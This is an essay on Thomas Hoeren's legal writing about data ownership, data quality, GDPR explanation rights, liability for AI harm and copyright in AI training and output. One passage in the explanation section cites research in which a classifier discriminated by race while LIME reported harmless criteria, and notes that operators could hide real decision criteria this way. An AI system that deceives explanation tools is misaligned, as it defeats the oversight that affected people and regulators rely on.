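# Thomas Hoeren on liability and legal regulation of artificial intelligence

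## Hoeren's career and his argument about who owns data

Thomas Hoeren is a German jurist who works on the law of software, data and the internet. He holds a chair at the University of Münster and directs its Institute for Information, Telecommunication and Media Law (ITM). He trained in theology as well as law, and in the late 1980s he wrote his doctoral thesis on software as a purchased good. He was also a court of appeal judge for some years. The author's note to *Ein Treuhandmodell für Autodaten?* (2018) lists his teaching subjects as civil law, business law, civil procedure and legal informatics.

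Much of his writing is for practitioners. He edits the *Handbuch Multimedia-Recht* with Ulrich Sieber and Bernd Holznagel, and offers a free script on internet law, *Skript Internetrecht*. In his preface to its April 2014 edition, he sorts the law by what a business needs online: an address, content, advertising, contact with customers and data about them. He also ran a legal advice service for universities in North Rhine-Westphalia until the end of 2023.

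Hoeren has a low opinion of what became of information law. In *Das Informationsrecht ist tot, es lebe das Informationsrecht* (2021), an essay in honour of Sieber, he recalls the 1970s and 1980s, when the field had a handful of specialists who all knew one another. Then research money arrived, along with scholars whose project of a common European law of obligations had collapsed. He also blames information lawyers, himself included, for working as loners. Copyright annoyed him most. After the EU adopted its copyright directive, he stopped giving his general copyright lectures in Münster because he thought the authors' associations had once again sided with the companies that exploit authors. He still thinks the field has a future if its scholars return to careful work on legal concepts. His argument about data is an example of such work and of how it can go wrong.

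### What ownership would add

German private law distinguishes absolute rights, which hold against everyone, from contract claims, which bind only the other party. Ownership is the standard example of an absolute right. Under § 903 of the Civil Code (BGB), the owner of a thing may do as he likes with it and exclude everyone else. But the Code defines a "thing" as a physical object, which includes a hard disk but not the file stored on it.

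The difference matters most when something goes wrong between people who have no contract. § 823(1) of the Code obliges anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right" to pay damages. Financial loss alone is not enough. The "other right" must be enforceable against everyone, as ownership is. Separately, under § 823(2), a person who breaks a statute meant to protect others owes damages to those it protects. If that statute is a criminal one that requires intent, a careless act does not create liability under § 823(2).

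Suppose a technician carelessly wipes files that a company keeps on a rented server. The company does not own the disk, and the technician has committed no crime and has no contract with the company. The company may have a claim against its hosting provider, but it has one against the technician only if data count as an "other right". In 2021 Hoeren was still complaining that tort law protects only against the worst case, the complete loss of data, and even then by treating it as a loss of property.

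### From criminal law to data ownership

In 2012 the car manufacturer Daimler asked Hoeren who owns the mobility data in a vehicle's data recorder. He later recalled in his chapter of *Rechte an Daten* (2020), edited by Tereza Pertot, that hardly anyone had worked on the question. He looked for an answer in criminal law, which already protected data regardless of their content. Under § 303a of the Criminal Code, anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses, disables or alters data faces up to two years in prison or a fine, but the provision does not specify whose data they are.

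Hoeren's 2013 article in the journal *MMR* tried to fill that gap and apply the answer in civil law. Hirotaka Harada (原田, 2021) reconstructs the argument in *ドイツの「データ所有権」論争に関する序論的考察（⚒）*, a study of the German dispute. § 303a directly follows the offence of damaging property, which Hoeren took as a sign that the legislature saw data as close to property. Judges need a rule for assigning data in any case, because the constitution requires crimes to have clear limits.

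Hoeren argued that data belong to the person who creates them, for instance by entering them. He took this criterion, which rests on the technical process by which data come into being, from the criminal lawyer Jürgen Welp, who had proposed the act of writing (*Skripturakt*) as the test in 1988. It applies even if someone deliberately writes data onto a stranger's disk. The writer acquires the data, and the owner of the disk can demand their removal. Hoeren rejected assigning data to the owner of the storage medium. A cloud provider that lends out disk space has no more claim to the customer's files than a landlord has to the tenant's furniture. He also rejected assigning data to whoever thought up the content, because § 303a would then extend copyright and punish acts that copyright law does not.

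Hoeren extended this reasoning to civil law in *Outside-In-Perspektive* (2014), written for a Swiss audience. German sales law already covers "other objects" besides things and rights, including data. Most of these objects, such as ideas and know-how, have no owner, and a seller merely hands them over. Hoeren argued that data differ because one can separate them from other data and distinguish their possessor from the person entitled to them. § 303a of the Criminal Code shows that the entitled person may exclude others. He therefore applied § 903 of the Civil Code by analogy and called a limited form of data ownership necessary and possible.

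He conceded that this conclusion does not follow strictly from sales law, which is a large concession. § 303a forbids only a few harmful acts, and copying is not one of them. A full owner may also use the object, sell it and keep others from using it, but a ban on deleting or altering data does not grant those powers.

*Big Data and the Ownership in Data* (2014) discusses two judgments that seemed to support Hoeren's argument. In 2013 the Nuremberg court of appeal applied the act-of-writing test to former employees who had deleted business contacts from company laptops. It found that they had committed no crime, because they had created the data themselves. In 2007 the labour court of appeal in Saxony had upheld the dismissal of an employee who returned a laptop after deleting Outlook from it. Hoeren reconciled the two by adding a rule for civil law that whoever creates data owns them, unless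 they are created for an employer or client, who then owns them. The rule is sensible, but it moves the test away from the act of writing and towards who ordered the work.

Harada reports that nearly every later study of data ownership cites the 2013 article as leading prior work. Hoeren counted about twenty dissertations on whether a right to own data would make sense.

### Who writes the data in a car?

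Hoeren's argument began with the case of a car, and it runs into trouble on that same case. He asks whether the data from the car's recorder belong to the buyer, the driver, the seller or the manufacturer, but never chooses. The following paragraphs try to apply his test to the main candidates.

When a driver brakes, the recorder logs the speed and the state of the brakes. If writing data means causing the entry, the driver owns the data, and a rental car would soon hold data belonging to many different drivers. The keeper (*Halter*), who runs the car at his own expense, does not enter any data. Hoeren's rule for commissioned data could favour the keeper when an employee is driving, but hardly when a private borrower is. The manufacturer decided what the recorder would log but was not present when it logged the data.

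Hoeren suggests borrowing a rule from British copyright law for data that no person enters. Under that rule, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. For car data, that might be the company that designed the recorder or the keeper who bought the car and put it on the road. Hoeren leaves the question to later research and the courts.

In Harada's account, Herbert Zech, a German jurist who took up the act-of-writing test soon after Hoeren, assigns the data to whoever bears the economic responsibility for producing them, which for a vehicle normally means the keeper. Hoeren moved some way towards this view. *Data Ownership* (Boerding, Culik and colleagues, 2018), an article he co-wrote, calls it a substantial weakness of the act-of-writing test that it ignores the person who sets the process going economically. But the article also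 notes that two parties usually invest in a sensor-equipped machine, its producer and its operator, and finds investment too difficult to apply as a test.

By then Hoeren had also rejected a proposal by the insurer Allianz that an independent trustee manage car data so that insurers could get access to them. The Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of an automated car to have certain data passed on after an accident. Hoeren objected that the keeper neither controls the data nor has any claim against the manufacturer to obtain them. Whoever has access to the data, he wrote, has won for the time being. He was describing the manufacturer's power in practice, and he did not award it the data as a matter of law in any of these texts, although the original question came from Daimler.

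Another weakness of the example is that Hoeren, in 2014, treated the recorder's technical data as unrelated to any specific person, which is why data protection law seemed to leave a gap. According to the standards body DIN, in *Daten im Auto lokal und vernetzt*, however, the federal data protection commissioner regards all vehicle data as personal, because the vehicle identification number or the licence plate links them at least to the keeper. On that view, data protection law fills much of the gap, but it still doesn't create ownership. It lets people object to the use of their data but gives them nothing they could transfer as an owner transfers a thing.

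### The case against a new right

In 2015 the justice ministers of the German states set up a working group, "Digitaler Neustart", to find out whether digitalisation called for new civil law. Its report, *Bericht vom 15. Mai 2017*, concluded that there was no need for an absolute right in data. According to Hoeren's summary in *Datenbesitz statt Dateneigentum* (2019), the group also found that no such right exists under current law.

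The group argued that anyone who wants a new exclusive right has to show that it would make society better off, because such rights restrict competition and the freedom of information. One justification might be that people would otherwise not invest in producing data, for example, but the group saw no sign of that. Companies already trade in data by contract and simply provide a download. The group called the existing mix of contract, tort, copyright, data protection and ownership of the storage medium a patchwork, but considered it tight enough. It would also be hard to decide whether a new right should cover every single piece of data, and whether it should go to the person whom the data concern, to whoever performed the act of writing, or to whomever the market regards as entitled. Conflicts with rights in the disk or the content would have to be resolved too.

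These are good reasons against legislation. The group was less convincing on machine-generated data. It argued that, in principle, such data go to whoever can in fact access them, and that competition law should correct bad results. In a connected car, that is usually the manufacturer. *Data access and control in the area of connected devices* (2018), a study published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes how manufacturers can sell licences and refuse access without any property right. Relying on factual control therefore also favours one party, in this case the manufacturer.

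Zech's criticism differs because he wanted an exclusive right in data. He agreed with the opponents of data ownership that current law contains no such right. Courts might recognise a purely defensive position under § 823(1), but a transferable exclusive right needs an act of parliament. He hoped that this right would encourage people to collect, disclose and trade data. Above all, it would settle who benefits when the contract does not specify this. Zech also noted that recording data keeps getting cheaper, which reduces the need for a legal incentive to collect it.

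Jürgen Kühling and Florian Sackmann examined the question from the consumer's side in a legal opinion for the federation of German consumer organisations and, as Hoeren notes, also rejected data ownership. Other opponents in Harada's survey point out that any number of people can use the same data at once, so the conflict that justifies ownership of land does not arise. Florian Faust addressed the case of the careless technician directly. He argued that if negligent deletion goes unpunished, parliament can pass a protective statute, and liability would then follow under § 823(2). His answer is narrower than Hoeren's and fits the harm better, but it also depends on a statute that parliament has not passed.

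### From ownership to possession

Hoeren's retreat from data ownership was uneven. In the spring of 2018 he already wrote, in *A new approach to data property?*, that the EU directive on trade secrets revealed the problems of establishing an absolute right to data. Yet that December, in the article he wrote with Boerding and colleagues, he still defended data ownership as a theoretical concept. A month later, in *Datenbesitz statt Dateneigentum* ("data possession instead of data ownership"), he accepted that the ministers' report had made the old question obsolete and proposed possession as a way forward.

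In his chapter in Pertot's volume he went further, and one heading reads "Ich bin schuld!" (it's my fault). His mistake was probably to use "data ownership" as a handy label for a question about existing law, because other writers took it as an invitation to design a future right. He now considers it hardly tenable to claim that absolute rights in data exist. Only the most modest claim of the 2013 article survives, which is that § 303a is a protective statute under § 823(2), so victims of deliberate deletion or alteration can claim damages and an injunction. Most writers and some courts agree.

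Possession appealed to Hoeren because it is weaker than ownership and rests on facts. German law protects a possessor from having a thing taken away even if the possessor doesn't own it. He acknowledges that the Code ties possession to actual control over a thing, and that data are not things. Even setting that aside, he finds it unclear what counts as control over data, whether an act of writing is enough to establish it, and whether the law can protect possession of something that nobody can own.

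Hoeren found a precedent in Julius Seligsohn's 1921 writing on trade secrets, which described "possession of a secret" as a person's actual control over it. Seligsohn also saw that the Code's rules on possession do not fit secrets, because two people can share a secret without the first losing it. The same is true of data, since copying a file leaves the original in place. Hoeren still thought the idea worth pursuing, but did not work it out.

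Instead he ended with the German Trade Secrets Act, then still a bill. It protects information that is not generally known, that has economic value for that reason, and that its holder guards with reasonable secrecy measures. (The final version, in force since April 2019, also requires a legitimate interest in secrecy.) The holder is whoever lawfully controls the secret, which need not be the person who created it. An act of writing is therefore not enough, and a company has to take measures such as encrypting its data and binding its partners to confidentiality. Hoeren criticised the bill for leaving "control" undefined and not addressing insolvency. But he expected it to cover much company data, including data from Daimler's recorders if the company took proper measures, and he concluded that any exclusive right in data would probably become secondary.

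This answer to Daimler's question suits Daimler, because the manufacturer is the party that can encrypt the recorder, and neither the driver nor the keeper gains anything. Hoeren does not say this explicitly. In 2021 he still hoped that a broader view of property law might one day resolve data ownership.

### What the Data Act settled

The EU has since regulated car data through access rights rather than ownership. Eckardt and Kerber (2023), in *Property rights theory, bundles of rights on IoT data*, start from the observation that no legal rights exist for much of the non-personal data from connected devices. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product a right to access the data it generates and to have them shared with others. For a car, the consultancy PwC, in *EuGH zur FIN als personenbezogenes Datum*, gives the keeper as an example of the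 user and the manufacturer as an example of the data holder. The manufacturer may use non-personal data from the car only under a contract with the user.

So the keeper now has the claim against the manufacturer that Hoeren found missing in 2018. The user's right falls well short of ownership because it does not hold against everyone, though some jurists ask whether it amounts to ownership indirectly. The Act also limits the solution that Hoeren expected from trade secret law. A manufacturer can require confidentiality measures before it hands over secret data, but it can refuse outright only in exceptional cases.

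Hoeren did not apply this argument to the training of AI models, and the following inferences are not his. A factory operator might put temperature readings online that are neither personal nor secret nor under copyright. If no absolute right in data exists, the operator cannot forbid a developer to train on them merely by claiming to own them. He can restrict access by contract, but the contract binds only those who sign it. A database right may protect the collection if he invested substantially in assembling it. Investment in creating the data does not count, as Hoeren noted from the case law of the European Court of Justice.

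Under the Data Act, a manufacturer that wants to train a model on non-personal data from its customers' connected products needs their agreement by contract. An outside developer can obtain such data if a user asks the manufacturer to share it, but may not use it to build a competing product.

Someone who secretly alters a training set to spoil the resulting model may commit the offence in § 303a and owe damages under § 823(2). A court would then have to decide whose data they were, the question Hoeren took from Welp in 2013. This is the only point here where his answer, the act of writing, is still useful. It is incomplete for a set that thousands of sensors have filled without anyone typing, as it was for the car.

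## Data quality, explained decisions and liability for damage

A company that holds data lawfully can still do harm if the data are wrong. Hoeren took up this problem while the dispute over data ownership continued. In *Big data and the legal framework for data quality* (2017), he complained that lawyers often discussed the power of companies like Google but rarely asked about the quality of their data. His cautionary example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from search queries and got it wrong. He returned to the subject in *Big Data and Data Quality* (2018), a chapter in *Big Data in Context*, the open-access volume he edited with Barbara Kolany-Raiser for a federally funded research project.

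### What counts as good data

Hoeren takes his definition of data quality from the Chinese researchers Li Cai and Yangyong Zhu, whose model has five dimensions: availability, usability, reliability, relevance and presentation. Reliability is the most demanding and includes accuracy, consistency, integrity and completeness. Presentation matters because a correct result that people misread can do as much damage as a false one. Hoeren concludes that quality depends on the whole process, from the first entry to the final report. He also thinks "right" and "wrong" don't suit big data well, because its results are correlations and probabilities. In his view, treating a probability as a fact is one of the biggest sources of liability in the field.

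Hoeren found two existing rules to build on. One is the accuracy principle of data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It goes back to American and OECD texts and appeared in the EU directive of 1995, but Germany never put it into national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, repeats it in Article 5 and backs it with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Hoeren called this change disastrous because nobody can say exactly what "accurate" means. The German text uses *richtig* (correct), which suggests a yes-or-no question, while the English word comes from engineering and allows degrees. He prefers the engineering sense for Article 5 and the yes-or-no sense for Article 16, which lets people have false data about themselves corrected.

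The wording of Article 5 supports Hoeren only in part. It measures inaccuracy by the purpose of the processing, as an engineer would, but it also requires companies to erase or rectify inaccurate data, which ties it closely to Article 16. His view of fines is easier to follow. He argues that a company can breach Article 5 even if nobody has suffered harm, but that the authorities should be very cautious about imposing fines.

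The other rule concerns scoring, which means calculating the probability that a person will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. § 28b of the old Federal Data Protection Act, now § 31, requires a scientifically recognised mathematical-statistical method and data that are demonstrably essential to the calculation. The company that uses the score has to prove both. Hoeren noticed that the wording doesn't limit the rule to credit checks, so it might cover many other kinds of big data analysis.

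Yet he thinks neither rule belongs in data protection law. Someone who gets a loan because the agency mixed up his data with his rich uncle's has no reason to complain about inaccuracy. Companies suffer from false data too, but data protection law protects only natural persons. And a data protection authority would have to hire mathematicians before it could judge a scoring method. Hoeren wants the market and general civil law to deal with bad data.

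### The gap in civil law

Civil law was poorly prepared for this task. German courts had dealt with information mainly in the form of books. According to Hoeren, they let buyers complain about missing pages or a completely obsolete statute book, but hardly ever about false content. In 1970 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reasoned that no reader can expect a book to be free of misprints. Hoeren traces this leniency to the constitution's guarantee of artistic and academic freedom, which favours authors and publishers. He sees no reason to extend the same leniency to companies that sell data.

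He found American law just as antiquated. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts relied on an encyclopedia and ate highly toxic mushrooms. They sued the publisher and lost, because the court counted only physical objects as products and did not expect publishers to check their authors' facts. Hoeren does not mention that the judges said software might be treated differently if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

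Tort law gives little protection to people who have no contract with the source of the data, since § 823(1) of the Civil Code does not cover purely financial loss. Section 824 covers such loss when someone spreads false facts that endanger another person's credit. But in 2011 the Federal Court of Justice treated a credit assessment as a value judgement, which falls outside § 824 unless the underlying facts dominate.

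Hoeren's remedy divides the process into input, processing and output. Sellers of raw data would owe their buyers data of a certain standard, and analysts would owe their clients results fit for the purpose. Outsiders could sue in tort, and courts would use data quality standards to decide whether an analyst had been negligent. Analysts would also have to record the tools they used and reveal the basis of their assessments.

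The contract part is sensible, but the tort part does not close the gap Hoeren describes, because a stricter test of negligence helps only claimants whose loss the law already covers. He also hoped that technical standards, such as ISO's, would define what people may expect. A year later he quoted with approval a Canadian judgment, *Nammo v. TransUnion*, in which the court warned that the practices of a whole industry may be unlawful.

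### What a company has to explain

Hoeren took up the duty to reveal the basis of an assessment in *KI und Datenschutz* (2018), which he wrote with Maurice Niehoff, a research assistant at his institute. They start from Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Hoeren and Niehoff treat a decision as solely automated unless a human considers its substance. A clerk who only presses "OK" does not do this, and neither does an engineer who corrects the system during training, which they compare to maintenance.

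Hoeren and Niehoff call Article 22's ban on automated decisions a blunt sword because it exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. They therefore attach more weight to the rights to information. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people about automated decisions without being asked, and Article 15 lets people request this information themselves. In each case the company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Since people need this information to challenge a decision, Hoeren and Niehoff conclude that it must enable them to check the decision. Article 12 also requires it to be in clear and plain language.

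Most German writers thought the company did not have to disclose its formula, because trade secrets are protected. In 2014, under the old law, the Federal Court of Justice refused to let a woman see the formula behind her score at SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. The Nuremberg court of appeal had remarked in 2012 that "comprehensible" does not mean "recalculable". Hoeren and Niehoff want courts to weigh the interests in each case, which may sometimes favour disclosure. They doubt that an algorithm is of any use to a competitor without the source code. This argument is weak for credit scores, because the weights are the valuable part and the rest of the program is easy to write.

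They add that even the developers of a neural network often cannot say how it reaches a result. They see no point in disclosing the original algorithm or the training data, because the network keeps changing itself. This exaggerates the difficulty, since developers usually freeze a network before putting it to use, and the operator can store the version used for a decision. But the person affected still could not understand the decision from millions of numerical weights.

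Hoeren and Niehoff require the operator to disclose the core criteria of the decision and to find them with the best technique available. They discuss two such techniques. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network from the result and produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced it. If the software recognised a dog, the map might highlight the snout. The other technique, LIME, varies the input slightly, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to these results. For a refused loan, it might return "unemployed", "debts" and "SCHUFA entry". Because such methods only approximate what the network does, the operator must also warn people that other criteria may have played a part.

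They call the approximation very reliable, which is too generous. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race while LIME reported harmless criteria. An operator could hide a system's real criteria in the same way.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), reject a right to have individual decisions explained. They accept only a duty to describe in general how the system works. The timing in Article 13 supports them, because a company owes this information when it collects the data, usually before any decision has been made. The German paper treats data collection and the decision as simultaneous. The later English version, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection Law*, omits that sentence. Article 15 is a better basis for Hoeren and Niehoff, since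 people can use it after the decision.

### A diagnosis by software

In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Diagnoses and the Right to Explanation* (2018), Hoeren and Niehoff ask how patients can keep trusting their doctors, and how anyone can verify a decision, when software takes over part of the work. The following example applies the test from their general paper but is not theirs.

Suppose a clinic's software examines a photograph of a mole, classifies it as harmless and cancels the patient's appointment with the dermatologist. Article 22 applies because no human has reviewed the case and a mistake could kill the patient. Because the data concern her health, the clinic also needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

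The patient asks for the reasons, and the clinic gives her a heat map showing which parts of the image affected the result. If the map highlights the edge of the mole, the result looks at least plausible. If it highlights the ruler that a nurse placed next to the mole, the patient has good grounds to demand that a doctor examine her. But the map may also highlight the mole when the diagnosis is wrong, and it does not show how the mole's colour or shape affected the result. The clinic would have to tell her about this uncertainty.

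If the dermatologist studies the photograph, reads the software's result and reaches her own conclusion, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the special duty to explain the software's logic disappears. The duty remains if she approves every result without reading it. The patient will rarely know which happened, and this is the main weakness of a test that depends on the doctor's thought process.

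The GDPR matters here because patients have few alternatives. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right...* (2024), an article in the *Medical Law Review*, neither traditional patients' rights nor the EU AI Act includes a right to refuse automated medical decisions. The AI Act does provide a legal basis for transparency. But what makes an explanation meaningful in clinical practice remains largely undefined, according to an article by Anshu Ankolekar that Healthcare in Europe summarises in *Do patients have a right to understand health AI?* (2026).

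### Two rulings from Luxembourg

The Court of Justice of the EU has since tested both parts of this theory. Hoeren and Niehoff thought that Article 22 applies when a company calculates a score and its system acts on it automatically. They thought it does not apply when a credit agency supplies the score to a bank, because the agency only prepares the bank's decision.

The Court rejected this view in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise nobody would owe her an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it did not know how the score was calculated.

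Hoeren and Niehoff had missed this gap. Under their approach, the bank would have had to explain a calculation it had never seen. Their test came close to addressing the problem, since a bank clerk who turns away everyone with a low score does little more than press "OK". They had also argued that the GDPR leaves room for Germany's scoring rule in § 31. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case seriously doubted this, and the Court of Justice left the question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

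*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025, supports them much better. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company could tell her, for example, how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

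This is close to what Hoeren and Niehoff proposed in 2018, and it is hard to reconcile with the general description that Wachter and her co-authors had in mind. One difference could become important, because Hoeren and Niehoff accepted the best available approximation. LIME describes a simple substitute for the real model, and the Court did not decide whether such a substitute shows what the company "actually applied". It is safer to run the real model again with, say, a higher income and tell the customer whether the answer changes.

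### Who pays when the software is wrong?

Suppose the mole was a melanoma and the patient needs much heavier treatment a year later. Hoeren has written little about who should pay for harm of this kind. His fullest discussion is the proposal on input, processing and output at the end of the 2017 article. The proposal deals with bad data in general, and mostly with financial loss, rather than offering a theory of liability for AI.

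Hoeren edited *Künstliche Intelligenz – Ethik und Recht* (2022) with Stefan Pinelli, but it contains little of his own writing. In the opening chapter, the editors argue against three "myths": that AI has a clear definition, that there is such a thing as AI ethics, and that the law sets clear requirements for AI. They then discuss contracts for data and AI, and the return and deletion of data. Liability for damage is not among their headings.

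Among the other contributors, Dorn writes about the user's perspective, Grunwald about responsible design, and Rudschies, Schneider and Simon about ethics guidelines. Three chapters deal with fairness. Guggenberger compares the United States and Europe, Kevekordes, Hauer and Amir Haeri assess fairness measures for personnel decisions, and Hoffmann, Vogt, Hauer and Zweig discuss whether algorithms should take protected characteristics into account. In *KI, Demokratie und das Recht*, Djeffal considers how to make AI more democratic. Orwat and colleagues discuss risk regulation, Haag and Risthaus discuss the GDPR as a model for regulating AI, and Lin discusses Chinese legislation. Another chapter by Haag, on when the law should attribute an algorithm's discrimination to the employer who uses it, comes closest to liability.

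Other German jurists have gone much further than Hoeren. Zech organises the problem around the risks that AI creates, two of which Wilmer explains in the lecture slides *KI-Haftungsfragen*. The autonomy risk is that a system causes damage through a decision nobody could foresee, which makes it hard to prove fault. The opacity risk is that nobody can trace a mistake to the training data, the programming or the system's own learning, which makes it hard to prove causation. Zech wants those who can control the risk to be liable, and considers social insurance where nobody clearly can. Hoeren's duty to keep records would reduce opacity, but his reliance on negligence leaves victims to bear the autonomy risk.

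Beckers and Teubner, in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, propose three liability regimes. If the software reached the diagnosis on its own, the clinic would be liable for it much as it is for a human assistant. If doctor and software work together so closely that no one can separate their contributions, the network behind them would be liable. A collective fund would pay for damage from many interconnected systems. Their claim that nobody is liable under current law if everyone involved was careful goes too far, because product liability does not require fault. Until now, however, lawyers have disputed whether software is a product, and the victim has had to prove the defect.

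The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses both points. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable without fault for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or its causal role once the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, which covers products put on the market after that date. The German statute was still a government draft when van Hövell (2026) presented *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation* in June. She also lists the older routes to compensation, such as the manufacturer's liability in tort.

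This improves the patient's position but does not guarantee that she wins. No diagnostic method finds every melanoma, so a single miss does not prove a defect. Her case is stronger if the developer trained the software on too few images of skin like hers, because poor data quality is then evidence of a defect. The standards Hoeren called for could help a court judge that quality. It is less clear whether she could also sue the supplier of the images, because the directive now treats software as a product but still excludes mere information, such as the contents of an encyclopedia.

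The directive does not cover people who lose only money, such as a borrower with a wrong credit score. They can claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which provides compensation for financial and other damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Hoeren does not discuss this claim in his articles on data quality, although it fills much of the gap he describes.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have made fault-based claims easier. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 together with its plan for product liability, and the Arbeitsgruppe Digitaler Neustart, the justice ministers' working group, examined both. Under the directive, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a person's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. It would have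 left national law to determine which losses count, so in Germany § 823(1) would mostly still not have covered purely financial loss. A company that loses a loan because of a wrong rating also has no claim under Article 82, which protects only natural persons. Unless it has a contract with whoever produced the rating, it still depends largely on the tort rules that Hoeren called worthless in 2017.

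## Copyright in AI output and training data

Copyright is an absolute right, so it does not have the gap that Hoeren discusses throughout his writing on data. Generative AI instead raises the questions of who, if anyone, holds the copyright in a text that a program has written, and whether developers may copy other people's works to build the program.

Hoeren addressed copyright in both AI output and training data within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He wrote an editorial for *MMR*, "'Geistiges Eigentum' ist tot – Lang lebe ChatGPT" ("intellectual property" is dead, long live ChatGPT), whose title plays on the same formula as his 2021 essay on information law. In March 2023 he followed it with a more sober text, a legal opinion for universities on AI writing tools. The opinion, which does not bind courts, forms the second half of *Didaktische und rechtliche Perspektiven auf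 KI-gestütztes Schreiben in der Hochschulbildung* (2023), edited by Peter Salden and Jonas Leschke. According to Hoeren's institute, ITM, the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned it.

### When a user is the author

Hoeren starts from two provisions of the Copyright Act (UrhG). § 2(2) protects only personal intellectual creations, and § 7 makes the creator of a work its author. Only a human can make such a creation, so neither ChatGPT nor a company can be an author or co-author. This holds even if readers cannot tell ChatGPT's text from a human's, or prefer it. If no human has shaped the text, it has no author and anyone may use it.

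Hoeren asks who made the essential creative choices, so a user can still be the author if the program is only a tool. Someone who makes a collage in Photoshop is plainly its creator. A person who feeds data to a program that assembles sentences from building blocks, and then arranges the result, may also make the important decisions, but the user of a neural network that needs only a single instruction usually does not. Hoeren admits that there is no fixed line between these cases.

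The following examples apply Hoeren's test but are not his own. A lecturer asks ChatGPT for 300 words on the rise of medieval Lübeck and puts the answer on her course website unchanged. She chose only the topic and the length, and ChatGPT generated the wording. The text has no author, so a colleague elsewhere may copy it without asking her.

Suppose instead that she spends an afternoon dictating the order of the argument, the examples and the tone of each paragraph, and sends back every sentence she dislikes. Hoeren would accept copyright if she makes all the essential choices through her prompts taken together and the program merely carries them out. It is hard to say whether she does. "Make it livelier" leaves the choice of words to the program, but if she specifies the words, she is close to writing the sentence herself. She would also have to prove what she contributed, so she should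 keep the chat log.

The case is easiest when a user treats the AI's first answer as a rough draft, cuts half of it and rewrites the rest. Hoeren then regards the generated text as a source of ideas and the reworked version as the user's own work. Her copyright presumably covers only what she added, so anyone may use a sentence she left unchanged.

Hoeren is not consistent about how much control a user needs. His main test, whether the user made the essential choices, is the better one. But when he later discusses how to label AI text, he describes prompts that leave the program no room for chance. Hardly any ChatGPT user could meet that standard, because the program normally picks each word by probability. It is also stricter than the standard for photographers. In *Painer* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that a portrait photograph can be a work because the photographer chooses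 the pose, the lighting and the framing, although no photographer controls every detail.

Copyright in AI output matters for open teaching materials, which universities publish under Creative Commons licences. Such a licence has no effect on the lecturer's first text because that text has no copyright to license. If the program has worked someone else's paragraph into its answer, she would be licensing text that is not hers. Hoeren therefore advises against copying AI text word for word into these materials.

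### Copying works for training

Developers collect their training texts from Wikipedia, other websites and publicly accessible books, and copyright covers many of these texts. Hoeren reasons that a program that reads these works also stores them. Storing is copying under § 16(1) of the Act, even if the copy is temporary. Developers therefore need either the rightholders' consent, which they can hardly obtain for so many works, or a statutory exception.

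The most promising exception is § 44b, which permits copying for text and data mining. The Act defines this as the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information, in particular about patterns, trends and correlations. Training fits this wording fairly well, since a model learns from its texts which words tend to follow which. The argument against applying the exception is that the model then uses these patterns to write new texts, which may compete with the old ones. Jurists still disagree about whether the exception covers generative AI (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

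Hoeren emphasises that § 44b(2) requires developers to delete their copies once they no longer need them for the analysis, so the program may not store its training data permanently. No exception mentions the training of AI tools, he writes, and a court or the legislature will have to decide whether it is covered. He points to the first American lawsuits as possible guidance for Europe, although American copyright has different exceptions. He also thinks the answer will concern programmers more than users.

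This caution was reasonable in March 2023, but Hoeren left out a condition that German courts soon had to consider. Under § 44b(3), rightholders can reserve their works from text and data mining, and for works online the reservation must be machine-readable. A developer who ignores a valid reservation infringes copyright even if he deletes every copy on time.

### The Hamburg photograph

The photographer Robert Kneschke brought the first German test case when he sued the Hamburg association LAION. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the Federal Court of Justice's account of the facts. LAION took an American list of image addresses and descriptions, downloaded the images and used software to check whether each description matched its picture. It then published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links with descriptions, but without the images.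 One of the images, downloaded in the second half of 2021, was a preview of Kneschke's photograph from the website of a stock photo agency. The site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

Kneschke lost in the regional court in September 2024 and again in the court of appeal in December 2025. The appeal judges agreed with Hoeren's first step, that downloading is copying, but found two exceptions that allowed it. They held that comparing a picture with its description is an analysis under § 44b, so they did not have to decide whether later training a model also counts as one. The agency's ban did not help Kneschke because he had not shown that software in 2021 could read a reservation written in ordinary language.

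Developers may not be able to rely on that last point for long. Language models can now read a website's terms of use, so a court applying the same test could judge a download from 2026 differently.

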